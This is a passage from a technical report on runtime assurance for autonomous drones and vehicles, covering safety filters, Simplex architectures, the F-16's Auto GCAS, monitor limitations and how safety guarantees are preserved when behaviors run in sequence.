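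For the braking vehicle, u is its acceleration, h is d − v²/8, and the margin changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/4). With the simple choice α(h) = γh, the inequality becomes u ≤ 4(γh/v − 1). The number γ decides how early the filter steps in. The table gives the highest acceleration it allows, in metres a second squared, if the vehicle is still moving at 20 metres a second at each distance:

| Distance to the edge | Margin h | Limit with γ = 0.5 | Limit with γ = 2 |
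|---|---|---|---|
| 130 m | 80 m | 4 (no restriction) | 4 (no restriction) |
| 90 m | 40 m | 0 | 4 (no restriction) |
| 70 m | 20 m | −2 | 4 (no restriction) |
| 60 m | 10 m | −3 | 0 |
| 55 m | 5 m | −3.5 | −2 |
| 50 m | 0 m | −4 (full braking) | −4 (full braking) |

If a play holds its speed, a filter with γ = 0.5 starts to intervene at 90 metres, 40 metres earlier than a hard switch would. With γ = 2, the filter starts to intervene at 60 metres, and the vehicle has to brake more sharply. Both settings are equally safe if the model is exact. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) similarly uses a single parameter to choose between a permissive filter and one that intervenes early and gently.

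Choosing h is the hard part. The distance d doesn't work by itself because its rate of change depends only on the present speed, so u would drop out of the inequality and the filter would have nothing to adjust. The actuators must also be able to satisfy the inequality. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that safety constraints and actuator limits can conflict, which leaves the optimization without a solution. They derive tests that can rule this out in advance for some kinds of system. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for such cases, which brings back part of the Simplex design. Several filters on one vehicle can also conflict with one another.

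A filter can also keep a vehicle safe but prevent it from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyzes how a filter can create resting points and endless loops that the original controller did not have. For example, if a building stands exactly between a drone and its goal and the play commands "straight ahead", the smallest correction that avoids a crash may be to stop in front of the wall. The drone then hovers there until its battery runs low. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime filters check things like collisions and road boundaries, not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission within its remaining budget. In the terms used for plays, these filters enforce safety properties but not liveness properties.

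Engineers disagree about whether Simplex or a filter is smoother and needs less computing. Hobbs and colleagues write that filters eliminate chatter but need more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter among the problems of barrier-function filters and favors Simplex for vehicles with little computing power. An ideal filter is smooth, but one that runs at fixed intervals with noisy sensors may well lose some of that smoothness. How much computing a filter needs depends mainly on its type. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) timed filters on a desktop computer, using a 12-variable quadcopter model. An ordinary filter took about half a millisecond per step. One that allowed for every possible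 position error took 45 milliseconds, nearly half the time available if the filter runs ten times a second.

For library behaviors, a hard switch is also easier for an operator to understand than a filter. The operator can learn that the vehicle either follows the play or brakes, and a display can show which it is doing. A filter may change the play's path slightly for minutes at a time, and an operator watching the map cannot easily tell which turns come from the play and which from the filter.

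### Checking the backup plan at run time

The original Simplex architecture needs a backup controller that has been proven safe. The proof is easy for a controller that brakes in a straight line but hard for one that has to get 15 aircraft out of one another's way. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. In its design, a decision module checks every backup plan during the mission, so neither the primary controller nor the backup has to be trusted.

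At each step, the primary controller proposes one command. The backup controller builds a plan that begins with that command and then tries to bring the vehicle to safety. The decision module simulates the plan. If the vehicle would stay within its limits throughout the plan and forever afterward, the module stores the plan and carries out the proposed command. Otherwise, it discards the plan and carries out the next command from the last plan it stored.

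In one example, the vehicle drives toward the edge at 20 metres a second, with ten steps a second and no delay. It travels 2 metres per step and needs 50 metres to brake to a stop. At 52 metres from the edge, the new plan is to hold speed for one step and then brake. This takes 52 metres, so the module accepts the plan. At 50 metres, the same plan would still need 52 metres, so the module rejects it and uses the stored plan, whose next command is to brake. If the backup controller had malfunctioned at 52 metres and produced nonsense, the stored plan from the step before would have stopped the vehicle 2 metres short of the edge. The module also uses the stored plan if the check takes too long.

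The safety proof is a short induction. If the vehicle starts with a safe plan and the decision module only ever replaces it with another safe plan, the vehicle always has one. A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the primary controller stays in charge throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the backup controller always finds a safe plan when there is one, and the module accepts every safe plan.

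The design was tested on simulated robots that start on a circle and must cross to the opposite side without coming too close to one another. Both controllers were made to stop their calculations early to provoke errors. With seven robots, the backup controller produced a plan with crossing paths at step 11, and the module rejected it and used the stored plan to bring the robots to safety. With 12 robots on a circle of radius 10, the module rejected the proposed plan ten times, yet every robot reached its target. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724, above the required 1.7.

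The robots' test for safety "forever afterward" has a gap. The decision module accepts a plan if the robots keep their distance during it and the straight lines they travel afterward do not cross. But two robots moving toward each other on parallel tracks half a unit apart would pass that test and later come within half a unit of each other. The backup controller sends robots outward from the circle, so the case may never have come up in the simulations. The gap still matters because nobody has to verify the two controllers, so safety depends entirely on the decision module's test.

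Their test for aircraft is sounder. The simulated plan must end with every aircraft flying nearly level and every pair moving apart for several seconds. Two aircraft that are moving apart on straight, steady courses will never approach again. F-16s started at points around a large circle at 807 feet a second, and the primary controller steered each one straight across, toward a collision in the middle. For the backup, the researchers used neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. They applied the networks to groups of aircraft, although most analysis of the system has covered pairs.

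| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex (1,500 ft required) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone let them come closer than 500 feet, the usual threshold for a near-collision. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safe but sent them much farther off course than necessary, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly nearly straight. With 15, the aircraft settled into a pattern resembling a roundabout that nobody had programmed.

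The half-foot margin in the last row was possible because the decision module used the same aircraft model as the simulation. A real gust would use up that margin immediately. The checks also take time. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, or 15 aircraft in turn at less than four times real time. In the two seconds between decisions, it could simulate about seven seconds of flight for all 15, while crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. Giving each aircraft its own processor would extend this to nearly two minutes. Otherwise, many checks would not finish in time, and the stored plan would fly the aircraft more often than the primary controller would.

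### What uncertainty costs

All these designs need a model of the vehicle and an estimate of its state, and both contain errors. An engineer who wants the guarantee to hold anyway must allow for the worst combination. Suppose that the vehicle in the braking example may meet wet ground that cuts its braking from 4 to 3 metres a second squared, that its speed reading may be 1 metre a second too low, and that its position may be wrong by 5 metres. The switching distance grows with each addition:

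| What the monitor allows for, added line by line | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| Full braking, no delay | 50 m |
| Half-second delay | 60 m |
| Acceleration during the delay | 71 m |
| Wet ground | 91 m |
| Error in the speed reading | 99 m |
| Error in the position | 104 m |

In a square field 400 metres wide, a monitor with the 50-metre distance lets the vehicle drive at 20 metres a second in any direction only where it is at least that far from every edge, which is 56 percent of the area. With the 104-metre distance, the share falls to 23 percent. With the same errors but a speed of 10 metres a second, the distance falls to 39 metres and the share rises to about 65 percent. With more uncertainty, a commander must therefore accept either less ground for the play or a lower speed.

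The same pattern holds in the mathematics of more complicated vehicles. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses three nested safe sets, one for the ideal vehicle, a smaller one that allows for disturbances, and a still smaller one that also allows for errors in estimating them. For a monitor that simulates a backup maneuver, van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, replace the single predicted path with a tube that widens around it, and require the whole tube to stay within the limits. A longer backup maneuver ends with a wider tube, which is a reason to prefer quick ones.

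Errors in the state estimate are a particular problem because a filter can satisfy its inequality at the estimated position while the vehicle is somewhere else. Cosner and colleagues simulated a Segway whose estimated position was 0.4 metres behind its true one. With an unmodified filter, the estimate stayed within the limit, but the Segway crossed it after three seconds. They corrected this by subtracting from the inequality a term that grows with the largest possible error, which kept the Segway within the limit.

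Rober and colleagues measured the trade-off between safety margin and usefulness by flying a simulated quadcopter around an obstacle 1,000 times with each of several filters. With a position error of up to about 0.3 metres, the quadcopter hit the obstacle on 17.7 percent of flights when using an ordinary filter. A filter that allowed only commands safe for every position the quadcopter might be in prevented all collisions, but 2 percent of flights ran out of time and the others took slightly longer. Such a filter can fail to settle on a way around an obstacle, because going left is right for some of the possible positions and going right is right for others. The delays were much worse in a simpler planar model.

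The researchers' own best filter avoided every collision and had no timeouts. It uses a neural network to decide how much margin to add, so it gives up the formal guarantee. On a four-legged robot whose position estimate drifted, it was safe in all ten trials, while an ordinary filter was safe in seven. By the formula for records with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26 percent after ten successes. A filter of this kind is itself a behavior that needs testing, so it loses some of the appeal of runtime assurance.

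Even a proven filter guarantees safety only against the disturbances its proof assumes. In simulations in *LEAP-CBF* (2026), filters based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability allowed collisions when disturbances exceeded the assumed limits. The paper proposes assuming a limit on the total disturbance over the whole run instead, so a brief strong gust may count the same as a long weak one. This describes some kinds of weather better, but someone still has to choose that limit. If an operator calls a play in stronger wind than the filter allows for, both the play's guarantee and the filter's are lost.

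Sensors also limit how fast a vehicle can safely go, because a monitor can brake only for an obstacle it has detected. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a laser-based detector that is certain to find any obstacle tall enough for its distance, which gives a provably safe top speed. If the detector on the example vehicle were reliable only out to 71 metres, the vehicle's top speed would be 20 metres a second on dry ground with perfect readings. It would have to go slower on wet ground with the errors in the table.

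Bansal and colleagues consider the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck, and they propose two ways to improve it. In the first, when the monitor rejects a command, it sends the primary controller the limit that the command would have broken, and the controller proposes another command. The monitor overrides the controller only if the second command also fails. This doesn't reduce safety, because the monitor checks both commands. In the second, the monitor would use some outputs of the unproven software, such as the position of lane markings. Safety standards normally forbid this, and Bansal and colleagues allow it only under stated conditions on how faults can spread between components. An engineer who relies on this method has to show that those conditions hold on the actual vehicle, which again requires some proof about the unproven software.

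## How well has runtime assurance worked, and what does it leave uncovered?

The clearest record of runtime assurance in service comes from a crewed aircraft. US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since late 2014. The pilot is the primary controller, and the backup controller can only pull the aircraft away from the ground.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

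Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position, a model of its performance and a stored terrain map to repeatedly predict the path the F-16 would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. When that path would come within a safety buffer around the terrain, the system performs the maneuver. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

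On 5 May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country lost consciousness on a training flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. Hobbs and colleagues report that the student passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude, and the instructor shouted over the radio three times. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average rate of descent, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in about three seconds. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student woke during the maneuver and pulled harder.

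Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli arm told a conference that it had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel will soon fit the system to its F-16s, and the US Navy plans to install it on its F/A-18E/Fs and EA-18s, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

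Three-quarters of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent about 74 percent of all F-16 deaths. The published totals cannot confirm this because they count only the saves, not the dives in which the system should have acted and did not.

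By autumn 2010, the U.S. Air Force had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. Applying the 3/n rule to the flights puts the failure rate below about 3 percent. Applying it to the pull-ups would lower that bound to under 0.2 percent, but pull-ups on the same flight are not independent.

### Why preventing collisions came last

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

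In a 1995 study, researchers had pilots fly toward the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable, to decide when an automatic pull-up counts as a nuisance. From the results, the developers set a threshold 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a pull-up would still clear the ground. An automatic pull-up that starts after this threshold is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

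Several requirements under "do no harm" and "do not interfere" prohibit the system from activating during landing or aerial refueling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the maneuver. A sudden pull-up while a fuel boom connects two aircraft could cause the kind of accident the system is meant to prevent.

The drone boat that capsized its towboat had no such exclusion in its stand-off rule. Hobbs and colleagues use the term innocuity for the requirement that a safety mechanism have no unacceptable effect on the rest of the system. Engineers cannot establish innocuity from the equations of motion alone, since those equations do not include towlines or fuel booms. They also need a list of everything the vehicle does, including being towed, serviced and recovered.

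The same ranking may not suit an uncrewed vehicle, which has no pilot to startle. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with elevator doors, where failing to detect a person is much worse than reopening unnecessarily. A drone over an empty range could likewise turn back early with little harm, but each false alarm on a drone escorting a convoy would leave the trucks without cover.

Auto GCAS's task is also easier than that of most drone monitors. The ground stays still, the aircraft carries a map of it, and an F-16 has enough power for one maneuver to work almost everywhere. An aircraft that climbs poorly may need to turn away from a ridge instead of pulling up, so its monitor must also check that the turn is clear. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft use three or more maneuvers, and a common approach is to wait until only one still works and then perform it. The related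 system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine maneuvers.

### A standard for the trusted parts

ASTM International, a standards organization, published a standard for runtime assurance on uncrewed aircraft in 2017. The 2021 edition, F3269-21, extends it to aircraft in general. This edition uses the term "complex function" for the unproven software and surrounds it with trusted parts. An input manager checks the data that the other trusted parts use. A safety monitor determines whether the aircraft is about to break a limit, and one or more recovery functions can bring it back to safety. A switch determines whether commands from the complex function or a recovery function reach the aircraft.

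Under DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, developers assign each program a design assurance level from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence, much of which comes from tracing each piece of code to a written requirement. A neural network learns its behavior from data, so developers have little to trace. With the F3269-21 architecture, they can instead meet a high level with the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, and hold the complex function, such as a neural network, to a lower one.

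If a search play could steer a drone into an airliner's path, the trusted parts would need the level of evidence that a collision hazard requires, but the image-recognition network that guides the search would not. This saves a lot of work if the network changes every month. The developer still has to show that the chosen limits are right and that the recovery functions work on that aircraft, and using a standard architecture cannot establish either point.

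### Separating flight software from mission software

This kind of architecture works only if a fault in the complex function cannot spread to the trusted parts. Running the two on separate computers is one solution, but it adds weight and uses more power. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a single chip divided by a hypervisor, a program that gives each part its own processors and memory. One part runs the neural network on ordinary Linux, while the other runs the monitor and the backup controller and has sole control of the motors and the safety sensors.

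The researchers tried this on a small rover in a corridor. The monitor used laser distance readings to define three zones around the rover. It limited the speed to 1.5 metres a second in the outermost zone and 1 metre a second in the next. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person approved a restart. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more and the monitor slowed it near the walls, but the rover reached the end of the corridor.

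That second test also revealed a weakness in the design. The researchers had kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only two metres wide. They considered this safe partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre a second. The simulated attack raised that limit to 2 metres a second, so although the rover hit nothing, the safety argument for the side zones no longer held. A monitor does not provide runtime assurance in the full sense if it depends on the software it monitors behaving correctly.

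Timing was tight in the paper's other experiment, which balanced an upright pendulum. Sending the state to the neural network, running the network and returning its command took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle. A late command is safe because the monitor checks for fresh commands and can switch to the backup, but a slightly larger network would miss many cycles. A full guarantee also requires predicting the pendulum's next state before accepting a command. The researchers left out this step and noted that the problem it guards against had never occurred in their experiments.

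Klein and colleagues used the same kind of separation on drones. They kept trusted and untrusted software apart with seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers have proved correct. In a US defense research program, seL4 ran on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Hired attackers received full control of the compartment that ran the camera software but could not break out of it to disturb the flight.

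The US Air Force divides the software of its new uncrewed fighters along similar lines. The aircraft's maker supplies the flight software, and another company can supply the mission software, so the Air Force can replace the plays without changing the flight software. This division does not protect against faults in the flight software, such as the one in the YFQ-42A's autopilot. A monitor that checked only the mission software's commands would have passed them on to the faulty autopilot.

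The Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots that anyone can program over the internet, takes runtime assurance furthest. A filter based on control barrier functions prevents collisions, whatever the users' code does. Staff do not inspect the code in advance, which Hobbs and colleagues explain would be prohibitively difficult to do for each user. But conditions in the laboratory are favorable. Cameras track every robot's position in an arena 12 feet by 14, and the robots' equations of motion are simple enough that engineers can compute the set of safe states in advance. Drones that estimate their own positions in wind have neither advantage.

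### Staying safe while the mission fails

A runtime monitor might have prevented two of the failures described earlier. A limit on taxi speed would have stopped the Global Hawk from accelerating to 155 knots on the ground, and a boundary check could have turned the Fire Scout away from Washington's restricted airspace. In both cases the vehicle broke a limit that engineers could have written down beforehand, but a play can also fail without breaking any such limit.

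*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tests a monitor on a simulated car that has to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted regions and reach its goal on limited fuel. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor simulates several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission. A fallback controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

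The researchers injected faulty commands, such as one that skips a checkpoint, into 108 simulated drives for each type of monitor:

| Monitor | Missions completed | Drives with a mission fault detected | Drives that entered a restricted region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Vehicle safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

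The Simplex monitor has a zero in the third column because its design does not include the checkpoints or the fuel budget. The monitor in the third row detected many faults but did not save any more missions, because by the time the car had broken a mission rule it was usually too late to recover. A monitor also has to predict far enough ahead. The full monitor completed 52 percent of missions with a horizon of one step, 72 percent with four, and 73 percent with eight.

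In the battery example from model checking, a monitor that checks only for collisions or an empty battery would let the drone keep flying after it could no longer reach the convoy. A mission-level monitor could reject the play at once, or warn the operator a few ticks earlier, while another drone could still take over.

The fallback activated in all 30 failed drives that the researchers analyzed, but it was not enough. They conclude that detection works fairly well and that the weakness is mainly in recovery. But 24 of the 30 failures included a breach of vehicle safety, which the fallback was supposed to prevent. The fallback had not been proven to keep the vehicle safe, so the experiment shows that looking ahead improves the odds, but not that it guarantees safety. The monitor also rejected up to 11 percent of acceptable commands on fault-free drives, depending on how far ahead it looked.

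A mission-level monitor needs a correct description of the mission. It can keep a drone inside the area the operator outlined, but if the operator outlined the wrong valley, the drone will search that valley while staying within its safety and resource limits. Similarly, if planners had loaded a wrong target ranking into the Golden Horde bombs, the bombs could have flown to the wrong target without breaking any limit on speed, altitude or spacing.

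### When the monitor's own information is wrong

A monitor can act only on the data from its sensors and maps. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an F-16 whose inertial navigation unit has failed. If Auto GCAS relied on that unit, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks the parts it depends on and does not activate when one has failed. Other designs check for missing "heartbeat" signals and for readings outside a reasonable range.

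Switching the monitor off is acceptable in an F-16 because a pilot is still flying. On an uncrewed vehicle, doing so would leave the unproven play in sole control, so designers need another response, such as landing or returning home with the sensors that still work. Health checks also miss errors that look plausible. A monitor that used the same readings as the Watchkeeper's computer would have accepted the false touchdown too.

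Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of giving their laser-based monitor information about lane markings. An older version, which lacked this information, braked for anything nearby. In ten simulated drives past an obstacle that the main driving software had missed in the next lane, the older version stopped the car nine times. When the monitor could also use the driving software's estimate of the lane markings, the car completed seven of the ten drives. There were no collisions in either case.

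When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the driving software crashed in all ten drives without a monitor. Each of the two monitors stopped the car every time, which prevented a crash but also kept the car from finishing the drive. In a different simulator, the researchers tested their other idea, in which the monitor alerts the planner to the obstacle before overriding it. The planner found a way past in 29 of 39 drives, succeeding when it had begun to change lanes before the car reached the zone where the monitor must brake. The researchers have not yet run both ideas together in one vehicle.

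Bansal and colleagues prove that using the lane estimate preserves the original guarantee, which covers cases where only obstacle detection fails. The proof requires that neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depend on the other's output. It also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, though the guarantee still holds if an obstacle moves away from the car.

If lane and obstacle detection fail together, the new design is riskier than the old one. Suppose that a wrong lane estimate causes an accident by itself 10 percent of the time, that a missed obstacle does so 90 percent of the time if no monitor steps in, and that a wrong lane estimate misleads the monitor half the time. With both faults present, the formulas in the paper give these accident probabilities:

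```
older monitor             0.1                              = 10%
monitor using lanes       0.1 + 0.9×0.5 − 0.1×0.9×0.5      ≈ 50%
no monitor                0.1 + 0.9 − 0.1×0.9              = 91%
```

Bansal and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not cover double faults. How much this matters depends on how often the two faults coincide. In their experiment, one driving system produced both the lane estimate and the obstacle detections from the same camera and laser data, so heavy rain or glare could spoil both at once. Their definition of independence allows such a shared cause. For a team of drones, a shared satellite-navigation signal would be a similar weak point, because jamming it could cause errors in both the play and the monitor at the same time.

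### No safe way out, or no need for a monitor

Every design so far relies on a backup maneuver that ends somewhere safe, but some vehicles have no such maneuver. A gliding bomb is always descending, so its safe set cannot contain a state it can hold. Its designers can at best choose where it comes down, as with the failsafe location that the first two Golden Horde bombs hit. A small drone far out over water with a nearly empty battery may have no acceptable place to land.

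A fallback's safety can also depend on the surroundings, as the idling drone boats in the Navy exercise showed. An engineer who approves "stop" as the backup maneuver therefore has to state where stopping is safe, and either exclude other places from the operating domain or specify a different maneuver for them.

Hobbs and colleagues, who favor runtime assurance, also list cases in which engineers should not use it:

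- A simple controller can meet the requirements.
- Ordinary simulation and testing can give enough confidence in the controller.
- Engineers can verify the controller exhaustively.
- The system is critical neither to safety nor to the mission, in which case a monitor may be a needless complication.

Their reason is that a monitor makes the system more expensive and complex, adds parts that can fail, can increase the evidence needed for certification, and gives attackers more targets. They consider runtime assurance appropriate when the system is critical, only a complex controller can do the job, and no ordinary method can certify that controller.

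For a playbook, it makes more sense to apply this list to each hazard separately than to a whole behavior tree. When a model checker has fully explored a small tree, it has verified the tree's decisions, usually on a coarse grid and with perfect sensors, but not how close two real drones come in a gust. By the third item on the list, the tree may need no monitor for the rule "land when the battery is critical", but the same drones still need one to keep them apart.

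## Do guarantees survive when plays run one after another?

The search and escort plays can each have a correct guarantee and still fail when one runs after the other. Suppose search always ends with at least 25 percent battery in every drone, and escort needs 40 percent to stay over the trucks for an hour, because it uses half a percent a minute and leaves 10 percent for landing. If the drones find the convoy on a windy day with 28 percent left, they will be down to their landing reserve after 36 minutes.

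The missing check is that every state in which search can end must meet the entry conditions of escort. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) states this rule for funnels. A funnel is a set of states that changes shape over time and contains the vehicle throughout a maneuver, despite disturbances and small differences in the starting state. If F₁ is the funnel of a maneuver that lasts T₁ seconds, and F₂ is the funnel of the next maneuver, the two can run in sequence when

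```
F₁(T₁) ⊂ F₂(0)
```

If every possible end state of the first maneuver is a permitted starting state for the second, the combined maneuver is also a funnel. An engineer can then use the same check to attach another maneuver to it.

Engineers can fix the example by changing either play. They could make search stop at 40 percent battery, which would make it fail more often, or shorten escort to the 30 minutes that 25 percent allows. If the software only refuses to start escort on a low battery, the operator learns of the problem immediately, but the convoy still has no escort.

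A guarantee also has to cover everything the next play depends on. If the proof for the search play covers the battery but not the drones' final altitude or speed, an engineer has to assume that they may finish at any altitude and speed.

### Building a chain backward from the goal

Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek turned the rule into a method in 1999, with a juggling robot. As Colledanchise and Ögren explain, every controller has a goal and a domain, the set of states from which it reaches that goal. One controller "prepares" another if its goal lies in the other's domain. The engineer puts the controller that reaches the final goal at the top of a list, adds the controllers that prepare it below, then the ones that prepare those, and so on. Each controller runs only in the part of its domain that no controller higher on the list covers.

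For a drone returning to a charging pad, the list might have three entries:

| Controller | Works from | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Descend | within 2 m of the point above the pad | on the pad |
| Approach | within 500 m of the pad | within 1 m of the point above the pad |
| Return | within 10 km of the pad | within 100 m of the pad |

A drone 6 kilometres away runs "return" until it is 500 metres from the pad, then "approach" until it is 2 metres from the point above the pad, then "descend". If a gust pushes it 5 metres sideways on the way down, "approach" takes over again. Without such disturbances, the drone never goes back to an earlier play, so it switches at most twice.

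Finding the domains is the difficult part. *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* (2023) notes that their overlap can be hard to estimate for robots whose state has many variables. Underestimating a domain gives up some of the controller's usable range, while overestimating it produces a chain that hands the vehicle to a controller in a state that controller cannot handle.

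### What a behavior tree preserves

Colledanchise and Ögren show that a Selector can replace the list if its children are in the same order. Suppose the left child, "approach", takes at most 2 minutes and the right child, "return", takes at most 15. If "return" always ends where "approach" can take over, the Selector brings the drone to the point above the pad within 17 minutes from anywhere in either domain.

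The left child must also return Failure wherever it cannot work. If "approach" returned Running at 600 metres, the Selector would keep ticking it and never tick "return". The original proof implicitly assumes this condition, and *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) adds it explicitly.

*Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (Sprague and Ögren, 2018) uses a result about when a Sequence reaches its goal. The result requires the left child's success region to equal the right child's goal states plus the states from which it can reach them. If the success region is larger, the right child may start in a state from which it cannot reach its goal. If it is smaller, the right child may leave the region on the way to its goal, and the left child will interrupt it.

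This second mistake is easy to make with the convoy plays. An engineer might put the condition "battery at least 40 percent" to the left of the escort Action in an ordinary Sequence. The tree re-reads the condition at every tick, so a drone that starts at 41 percent stops escorting two minutes later, when the battery drops below 40. The engineer needs a condition that stays true as the escort proceeds, such as

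```
battery ≥ 10 + 0.5 × (minutes of escort left)
```

This requires 40 percent at the start, 25 percent halfway through, and 10 percent at the end.

Colledanchise and Ögren prove that their altitude-then-mission Sequence keeps a drone above its floor of about 300 metres if two conditions hold. The altitude play must always be able to recover from a band of states around its success region, and the band must be wider than any change the mission play can make to the state in one step. The mission play then cannot carry the drone across the band between two ticks, so the altitude play always takes over in time, whatever else the mission play does.

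The margin must account for speed as well as position. At ten ticks a second, a drone sinking at 20 metres per second drops 2 metres between ticks. If it can slow its descent by 5 metres per second each second, it needs another 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to level off. The altitude play must therefore take over at least 42 metres above the 300-metre floor. The result also requires a Sequence without memory.

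The proof covers only the hazard that the altitude play handles. Suppose the mission play is proven to stay out of a no-fly zone. If the drone sinks too low near the zone, the altitude play takes control and may climb straight ahead into the no-fly zone. The mission play's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the mission play is steering. Inserting a "stay out of the zone" play between the two wouldn't prevent this either, because that play receives no ticks during the climb. The altitude play itself has to avoid the zone.

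### Giving every play the same limits

*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (Ahmad and Leahy, 2026) reduces the problem to a vehicle on a line that can move one unit per second in either direction. One controller is proven never to let the vehicle go below 0, and the next is proven never to let it go above 1. The vehicle starts at 0.5, and the first controller drives it right for two seconds. It ends at 2.5, which is within the first controller's limit but outside the next controller's.

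They also simulated a wheeled robot in 3,000 random settings with two to five limits and two to six phases. When each phase enforced only one of the limits, the share of safe runs fell roughly as

```
P(safe) = (1 − p₀)^(n − 1)
```

where n is the number of phases and p₀ is the chance of a violation after each handoff. The fitted p₀ was 0.54 with two limits and 0.90 with five. Even with two limits, the formula gives a six-phase run about a 2 percent chance of staying safe. In a separate experiment, a robot crossing rocky terrain carried its heading from one phase into the next and drove up to 34 centimetres past the edge of a cliff. None of its 50 runs was safe.

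In the formula, failures come from the handoffs, but in another example the vehicle broke a limit before the first handoff. The more basic fault is that a phase could run without regard to a limit that applied to the whole mission.

Ahmad and Leahy's remedy is for every phase to enforce one combined limit. If h₁ to h_k are the margins to the separate limits, the combined margin is

```
h = −ε ln( e^(−h₁/ε) + … + e^(−h_k/ε) ) − ε ln k
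```

The value h is close to the smallest of the margins, minus an allowance that shrinks as ε does. Every phase keeps h at zero or above, so each phase ends where any other can safely start, and the phases can run in any order. All 3,000 runs were safe.

Enforcing the limits as separate constraints in one optimization did worse. With five limits and six phases, only 58 percent of runs were safe. Sometimes no command satisfied every constraint, so the robot carried out the unfiltered command. A backup controller might have kept some of these runs safe, so the comparison somewhat favors the combined limit. The safety theorem assumes that the actuators can always enforce the combined limit, which Ahmad and Leahy checked during the simulations but did not prove.

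Running a single safety monitor beneath all the plays applies the same idea to a playbook. Engineers still need to compare each play's end state with the next play's entry conditions, because a drone may be within every safety limit and still have too little battery for the next play, such as an escort.

### When switching causes the failure

Switching can also make a vehicle unstable when every controller is stable by itself, meaning that it shrinks any error toward zero. The control theorist Michael Branicky gave a standard example with two controllers, under which the state (x, y) changes at the rate A₁ or A₂ times the state:

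```
A₁ = [   −1    10 ]        A₂ = [  −1   100 ]
     [ −100    −1 ]             [ −10    −1 ]
```

In suitable units, x could be a drone's distance from its track and y its sideways speed. Under either controller, the state circles the origin about five times a second, and each turn ends 82 percent as far from the origin as it began. The path is an ellipse, about three times as high as it is wide under A₁ and about three times as wide as it is high under A₂.

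Now suppose that a rule selects A₁ when x and y have opposite signs and A₂ when they have the same sign. Every quarter turn then begins at the narrow part of an ellipse and ends at the wide part, which multiplies the state by √10. Over a full turn of 0.199 seconds, the growth is

```
(√10)⁴ × e^(−0.199) = 100 × 0.82 ≈ 82
```

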